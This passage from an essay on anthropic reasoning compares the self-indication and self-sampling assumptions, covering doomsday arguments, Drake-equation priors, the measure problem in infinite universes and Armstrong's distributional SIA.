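Armstrong argues that SIA and SSA are correct answers to different questions. He imagines that you drive into a dark tunnel, which shunts you into one of two lanes, and hear on the radio that there is one car in the left lane and 99 in the right. You can pool all the drivers you might be across the possible worlds and calculate the proportion in the left lane, or you can calculate the proportion in each world and take the average. Both methods give 1%. They give different answers only when the number of observers depends on what you are asking about, in which case the first gives the SIA answer and the second gives the SSA answer.

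We can measure the Beauties' success per guess or per multiverse. Suppose they all share one coin and guess "tails". Over many repetitions of the whole multiverse, two-thirds of their guesses are right, but they are right in only half of the multiverses. If each Beauty has her own coin and there are very many of them, two-thirds of the guesses are right in practically every multiverse, so both measures give the same answer.

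Armstrong finds the SIA questions more natural and thinks that the doomsday argument confuses them with the SSA questions. In any world, 90% of people are not among the first tenth to be born, but someone who knows their birth rank wants to know which world they are in. He compares this person to someone who has rowed 50 metres across a lake that may be 200 metres, 10 kilometres or 100 kilometres wide. Not having reached the far shore is no evidence about the width, because the rower would not have reached it in any of the three lakes. A supporter of SSA would reject the comparison, since every rower must pass through the first 50 metres, while SSA treats you as someone placed at random in all of history.

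### How much depends on the prior

Armstrong (2021) also thinks people exaggerate SIA's preference for large populations. In *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, he points out that if you have no exact copies, SIA multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that you would exist if it were true. Other observers become more probable only to the extent that their existence is correlated with yours.

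He illustrates this with a trillion planets and three different priors:

- Life is equally likely to exist on every planet or on just one. SIA favours the first theory by a trillion to one, and the expected number of inhabited planets doubles, from half a trillion to a trillion.
- Each planet independently has a 50% chance of life. Your existence tells you only about your own planet, and the expected number rises by half a planet.
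- Life exists either on all of the million planets that resemble Earth or on a tenth of all planets of every kind. The first theory has fewer inhabited planets but makes life on Earth ten times as likely. If the two start out equally probable, SIA cuts the expected number from about 50 billion to about 9 billion.

If the chance that a given planet has life is unknown, with mean μ and variance σ², then updating on life here multiplies the mean by 1 + σ²/μ². The effect is large only if your uncertainty is large relative to the mean. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Finding one dead planet, such as Mars, then brings it back to 1/2.

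Armstrong applied the formula to published estimates of the uncertainty in each term of the Drake equation, which multiplies terms such as the number of stars and the fraction of planets where life begins. The expected number of civilisations rose by a factor of about 7 per planet, 14 per star and 32 per galaxy. The increases per star and per galaxy are larger because they include further uncertain quantities that your existence is also evidence about. When he made a rough allowance for our not seeing any other civilisation in the galaxy, the increase per galaxy fell to a factor of 21.

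These numbers are modest next to the trillions in the presumptuous philosopher's argument, but they measure the change in an average, which can be small even when beliefs change a lot. If life exists either on every planet or on one in a trillion, and you start by thinking these equally likely, SIA shifts the odds by a factor of a trillion, but the average only doubles. If you start with odds of a trillion to one in favour of rare life, SIA makes the odds even, and the average rises about 250 billion times. SIA therefore has a small effect on the average if you already give abundant life a fair chance, but the effect can be enormous if you think abundant life is very unlikely.

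### What is at stake in practice

The choice between the rules sometimes matters enormously. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) calculates that the doomsday argument can count against a long or populous future by factors of more than 10⁴⁰. If astronomers reported a civilisation spread across a galaxy, someone who used SSA with all observers as the reference class would have to conclude that the report was a hoax, even if the prior chance of fraudulent data were only one in a billion, which would make the search for extraterrestrial intelligence nearly pointless.

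Lacki thinks SIA is no better, because nobody starts out believing that a galactic future is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction in 2100 and then returns to even odds on learning the date. This complaint is weaker, because SIA's formula uses only the number of people in your situation, so nobody has to hold the extreme belief first.

SIA favours a high rate at which expanding civilisations appear, but if the rate were too high, one of them would have taken over our galaxy before we evolved. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* combines these two considerations and narrows the plausible rates to within a few orders of magnitude. Because the rate is a global fact, SIA and SSA still disagree about it even if we assume a large universe.

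Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, argues that the choice of rule matters even though its implications are still unclear. He treats the presumptuous philosopher case as Sleeping Beauty with an immense number of awakenings on tails, so anyone who answers 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty has already accepted the reasoning that seems outrageous in the philosopher's case. He prefers SIA, partly because it blocks the usual doomsday argument. He thinks that ignoring the subject risks missing strong evidence about matters such as humanity's prospects.

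But SIA may lead to its own doomsday argument, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose one theory holds that only one planet in a billion produces a civilisation like ours, and that all of these civilisations become long-lived. A second holds that one planet in a thousand does, but that only one in a million of these civilisations survives. Both theories predict equally few long-lived civilisations, which fits the fact that we see no sign of any. The second has a million times as many people in our position, so SIA favours it by that factor. If the theories start out equally likely, our chance of survival is about two in a million.

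SSA is also pessimistic here. If the reference class includes everyone and civilisations are the same sizes as before, SSA favours the second theory by about 1,000 to 1 and puts our chance of survival at about 0.1%. SIA, which cancels the usual doomsday argument, makes that chance about 500 times smaller. Carlsmith is wary of drawing this conclusion, since SIA might instead suggest that we live in a simulation, or might give no usable answer if the universe is infinite.

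## Infinitely many copies: whether existing is still evidence

Step 2 of Turchin's argument is that your existence isn't evidence of anything if you were bound to exist somewhere. In *Anthropics in infinite universes*, Armstrong objects that the same reasoning would stop us from learning about gravity. In an infinite universe without gravity, objects in some places would still happen to move as if gravity existed. Somebody was therefore bound to see what looks like gravity whether or not it is real, so by the logic of step 2, our own observations aren't evidence for gravity. Since nobody reasons about gravity this way, Armstrong thinks we shouldn't reason about life this way either.

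In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) defend something close to this conclusion. They hold that if two cosmological models both guarantee at least one instance of our data, we cannot use the data to distinguish between them, however many copies each model contains. They call treating ourselves as a random draw a "selection fallacy" when no physical process selected us at random.

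Their example is a universe that goes through many cycles, each of which is either red or blue and may contain observers. One theory says that every cycle is red, and another that only some are. Suppose each cycle has a 1/1000 chance of containing observers, the second theory says that 1% of cycles are red, and you see red. If your evidence is only that somebody sees red, it favours the all-red theory by about 64 to 1 when there are 1,000 cycles. With a million cycles it favours neither, because somebody almost certainly sees red on both theories. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning leads to the same result.

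Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, reply with a textbook problem about two urns. One urn has two white balls and eight black, and the other has eight white and two black. You choose an urn at random and draw a white ball, so the probability that you chose the mostly black urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. But if you had learned only that your urn contains at least one white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2, because both urns do. They argue that science would be impossible if we used only facts of this second kind. For example, measuring how fast a particle decays would show only that the rate is not zero.

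*Typicality Defended* (2007) avoids the problem by requiring that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible sets of data add up to one. With a million cycles, the 1%-red theory makes it nearly certain that somebody sees red and nearly certain that somebody sees blue, so these two probabilities add up to almost two. If we instead use the share of observers who see each colour, red gets 1% and blue 99%, and seeing red favours the all-red theory by 100 to 1, however many cycles there are.

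This makes observing gravity evidence again, but not existing. Every observer exists, so the share of observers who exist is 100% on any theory. You could use SSA with a wide reference class, accept that observing gravity is evidence for gravity, and still agree with Turchin that existing isn't evidence for anything. Turchin's own reference class of exact copies is too narrow for this. Armstrong's analogy therefore shows that an observation can be informative even if somebody was bound to make it. To show that existence is informative, we need to compare the number of observers with something else, such as the number of planets or the amount of space.

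### Ratios in a growing sphere

In an infinite universe, even the share of observers who make a given observation is hard to define. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, compares the problem to fishing. If some lakes contain mostly large fish and others mostly small ones, catching a large fish suggests that you are at a lake with mostly large fish. But if every lake has infinitely many fish of both sizes, you can't find the chance of catching a large one by dividing the number of large fish by the number of all fish, because both are infinite.

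Armstrong's solution is to calculate the ratio for the observers inside a sphere, then let the sphere's radius grow. If the ratio approaches the same value wherever the sphere is centred, that value is the probability. Another option is to give distant observers less weight.

We can apply the method to the two hypotheses about the origin of life, that it begins on one planet in ten or on one in a billion. A sphere with a trillion planets contains about 100 billion inhabited planets on the first hypothesis and 1,000 on the second. The ratio is 100 million to one, however large the sphere. Applying SIA inside each sphere and then taking the limit therefore favours the first hypothesis by that factor, whereas comparing the infinite totals directly shows no difference.

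But the limit depends on how the observers are arranged. Suppose they live in concentric shells, each with twice as many observers as the one inside it, and the shells alternate between observers who see red and observers who see blue. As the sphere grows, the share who see red swings between about one third and two thirds and never settles. If the same observers were spread out evenly, the share would settle at one half.

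Another difficulty is that relativity gives "radius" no unique meaning, because observers in relative motion disagree about distances and about which events are simultaneous. Armstrong accepts this. He thinks different definitions of the limit answer different questions, but should give the same answer in most standard situations.

The choice of definition, which cosmologists call the measure problem, can make a large difference. In February 2026, one writer who broadly agreed with Armstrong listed some of the options, including counting observers by region, by moment of time, or along the path of a single particle. Counting by moment leads to the "youngness paradox". Inflation produces new universes at an accelerating rate, so at any moment most universes have only just begun. If the rate doubled every minute, universes that began an hour after ours would outnumber those of our age by about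 10¹⁸ to one, and you should expect to be one of the earliest observers your universe could produce. Azhar and colleagues consider this enough to rule out one such method. They note that with another method, whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends on the details of the theory.

The February list also includes the shortcut of assuming that you live in the kind of universe that contains most observers and ignoring the other kinds. Its author admitted that this is circular, because you need a way of counting observers to know which kind contains most of them.

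### Density or number

A commenter on Turchin's argument objected that possible multiverses can differ in their density of observers like you, and that SIA favours the denser ones. Turchin replied with two imaginary multiverses, each containing infinitely many observers, one with a thousand times the concentration of observers like you. You exist in both, so existing doesn't help you tell which one you are in. Neither contains more of your copies, because both infinities are countable, meaning that you could label the copies 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all countable infinities are the same size. For example, there are as many multiples of 1,000 as whole numbers, because you can pair 1 with 1,000, 2 with 2,000 and so on.

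This is why Turchin thought that SIA could favour only a higher order of infinity, though he was unsure about part of the argument. The commenter assumed that SIA should use the number of observers per unit of space, and that a unit of space is comparable between multiverses. Turchin assumed that it should use the total number of observers, regardless of how they are spread out. We can't use the finite version of SIA to decide who is right, because density and total number give the same ratio when two finite multiverses are the same size.

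However, Turchin also needs density to say where most of your copies live, because each kind of region in an infinite multiverse may contain countably infinitely many of them. By his own reasoning, neither kind would then have more copies than the other, and the fraction in the SSA formula, N(e)/N(R), would be infinity divided by infinity.

Gunter derives SIA and a version of SSA from a single formula that gives each observer a weight. SIA gives every observer a weight of one, while SSA divides a total weight of one equally among the members of the reference class in each world. If there are infinitely many observers, the SIA weights add up to infinity, and SSA can't assign weights at all, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to one. So if infinite numbers make SIA unusable, they make SSA unusable too, and SIA can't become a usable SSA.

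Turchin could answer that two regions of one multiverse lie in the same space, so a growing sphere can include both, whereas rival multiverses share no space. This distinction is reasonable if the rival theories disagree about the geometry of space or the laws of physics. It is less convincing if they disagree only about how often life begins, because we can then compare spheres of the same size.

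### How counting fails

More recently, Armstrong has argued that SIA is correct when you have no exact copies but has serious problems in infinite worlds. He lists five:

- **The weights may have no finite total.** Suppose that for every whole number n there is a possible world with 2ⁿ copies of you and a prior of 1/2ⁿ. SIA gives every one of these worlds a weight of one, and you cannot rescale infinitely many ones to add up to one.
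- **Infinite worlds all get the same weight.** If two worlds each contain infinitely many copies of you, SIA cannot say which is more probable.
- **Observations stop mattering.** If every possible observation occurs infinitely often in each world, SIA never updates on anything you see.
- **Our own universe may be such a world.** If it is infinite and random at small scales, even the strangest observations occur infinitely often.
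- **Invisible differences matter too much.** If one world consists of 1,000 identical copies of another, SIA favours it by 1,000 to 1, even though nobody in either could tell the difference. Any unrelated fact that is true only in the repeated world gets the same boost.

The third problem is step 2 applied to every observation, including gravity.

Armstrong also rejects the common argument that SIA proves the universe infinite, because the argument relies on a rule that fails in infinite worlds. He regards the conclusion as a reason to doubt this form of SIA. A supporter could claim only that, among finite universes, SIA favours larger ones without limit. That avoids infinite weights but doesn't establish that the universe is infinite.

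### Distributional SIA

Armstrong's alternative, distributional SIA, uses probabilities instead of counts and builds on a feature of ordinary SIA. In the original coin toss, there is one observer on heads, in room 1, and two on tails. Learning that you are in room 1 should halve the weight of tails, because on tails you had only a one-half chance of being there. SIA cancels this reduction by doubling the weight of tails beforehand. In general, it weights each world in advance to offset how improbable it is that you are any particular observer in that world.

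To do the same without counting, you sort the observers in each world into types and give each type a probability, pᵢ, of being yours. When you find out your type, the probability you had given it will on average be Σpᵢ². Distributional SIA divides the world's prior by this sum.

| Probabilities of the types | Sum of squares | Factor applied to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| One type | 1 | 1 |
| Two types, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 2 |
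| Two types, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Endless types: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | 1/3 | 3 |

If a world has n equally likely types, the factor is n, as in ordinary SIA. The factor is finite for any single world, even one with infinitely many types. Boltzmann brains hardly affect the factor, because squaring their tiny probabilities makes them even smaller.

Armstrong tests the rule on an infinite version of Sleeping Beauty. There are infinitely many galaxies with two rooms each, and one coin is tossed for all of them. Heads puts a Beauty in room 1 of every galaxy, and tails puts one in both rooms. Either way, there are infinitely many Beauties to count under ordinary SIA. If room numbers are the types, heads has one type and a factor of 1, while tails has two equally likely types and a factor of 2. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3.

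SSA gives 1/2 if we define its fractions by density, because everyone who exists is a Beauty with the same experience. Therefore, if we accept Armstrong's way of comparing the two worlds, SIA and SSA can disagree even when infinitely many copies of you are certain to exist.

That comparison depends on matching up the rooms within each galaxy. In a second version, one galaxy in a trillion is faulty and gets a Beauty only in room 1 however the coin lands. This hardly changes the answer, but "one in a trillion" is meaningful only if we measure how densely the faulty galaxies are spread through space. If half the galaxies were faulty, the types on tails would have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the probability of heads would be 38.5%. Ordinary SIA gives 40% for any finite number of such galaxies, so distributional SIA does not simply extend ordinary SIA to infinity.

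The method also leaves open what counts as a type. In the example about the origin of life, we could divide space into blocks of a billion planets and number the inhabited planets in each block. If each number is a type, there are about 100 million types when life is common and one when it is rare, so your existence favours common life by 100 million to one, which is the usual SIA answer. Armstrong suggests, more generally, using complete life histories as the types. If the mix of lives is the same on both hypotheses, the factors are equal and your existence favours neither, which is Turchin's answer.

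The result also depends on when you apply the rule. Suppose a world has three types with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and you learn that you are not the first type. The world's prior ends up multiplied by 1.33 if you apply the rule before learning this, and by 2 if you apply it afterwards. The two procedures agree on average over everything you might learn, but not in each case.

Distributional SIA can still produce weights with no finite total when there are infinitely many possible worlds. Armstrong avoids this by requiring every world to have at least one type whose probability is above some fixed minimum, which limits how large the factor can be. He calls the method "pretty agnostic" about whether the universe is infinite, because the answer depends on the prior and on whether you count identical lives separately.

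### Chance within a theory, and choice between theories

Azhar and colleagues instead treat uncertainty within a theory differently from uncertainty about which theory is true. Within a theory, they recommend the "principle of self-locating indifference", which says to reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your subjective state, across all the universes the theory allows. Your subjective state is everything you currently believe about yourself and your surroundings. Each possible universe counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by the number of observers in that state it contains.

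In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom will have a heart attack. The expected number of observers in your state is 1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3, and the expected number who will have a heart attack is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so your risk is 1 ÷ 5/3 = 60%. Averaging the risk in each universe, as SSA would, gives 67%. The principle is SIA with the theory's own probabilities as the prior, and they compare it to the 1/3 answer in Sleeping Beauty.

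One reply to the charge of a selection fallacy uses the example of five identical clones in rooms numbered 1 to 5. The experimenter also randomly assigns each clone a different number from 1 to 5. If all the clones bet that their room number is 5, exactly one wins, and the same is true if they all bet that their random number is 5. According to this reply, there is no reason to call one bet a matter of probability and not the other.

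When comparing theories, however, they reject SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Containing more observers doesn't make a theory more probable, and its probability changes only when you make a new observation. For each theory, you work out what fraction of the observers in your present state will see each result, then update on the result you get.

This solves a problem that Turchin's version of SSA has with the cosmic background radiation. Before you measure its temperature, the people in your state include some who will record 2.7 kelvin and some who will record 3.1. The reference class is narrow, but you choose it before the measurement, so the result can favour one theory over another. For evidence you already have, the authors suggest imagining the time before anyone discovered it. You can't do this with your own existence, because you were never in a subjective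 state in which you had yet to learn that you exist. So, as Turchin holds, your existence does not help you choose between theories, but this conclusion doesn't require every possible observer to exist.

Tomasik similarly argues in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that you can infer where you are in a huge multiverse by treating your indistinguishable copies equally, but you can't infer which multiverse exists this way. He adds that you might still have a practical reason to act as if you have many copies, since together they could do more good.

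The principle is meant for finite universes. Those who proposed it set the measure problem aside and expect their method to work in infinite universes once that problem is solved.

Even in a finite universe, the method's results depend on what counts as a single theory. Suppose that, under one theory, a random event early in the universe produced either one observer in your state or a million, with equal probability. The principle makes the larger number a million times as likely. If instead one theory guarantees one such observer and an equally plausible rival guarantees a million, the odds are even, although the possible universes and their initial probabilities are the same. To justify the difference, we would need a reason to treat physical chance differently from our ignorance of the laws of nature. SIA and SSA both avoid this problem because each treats the two cases alike.
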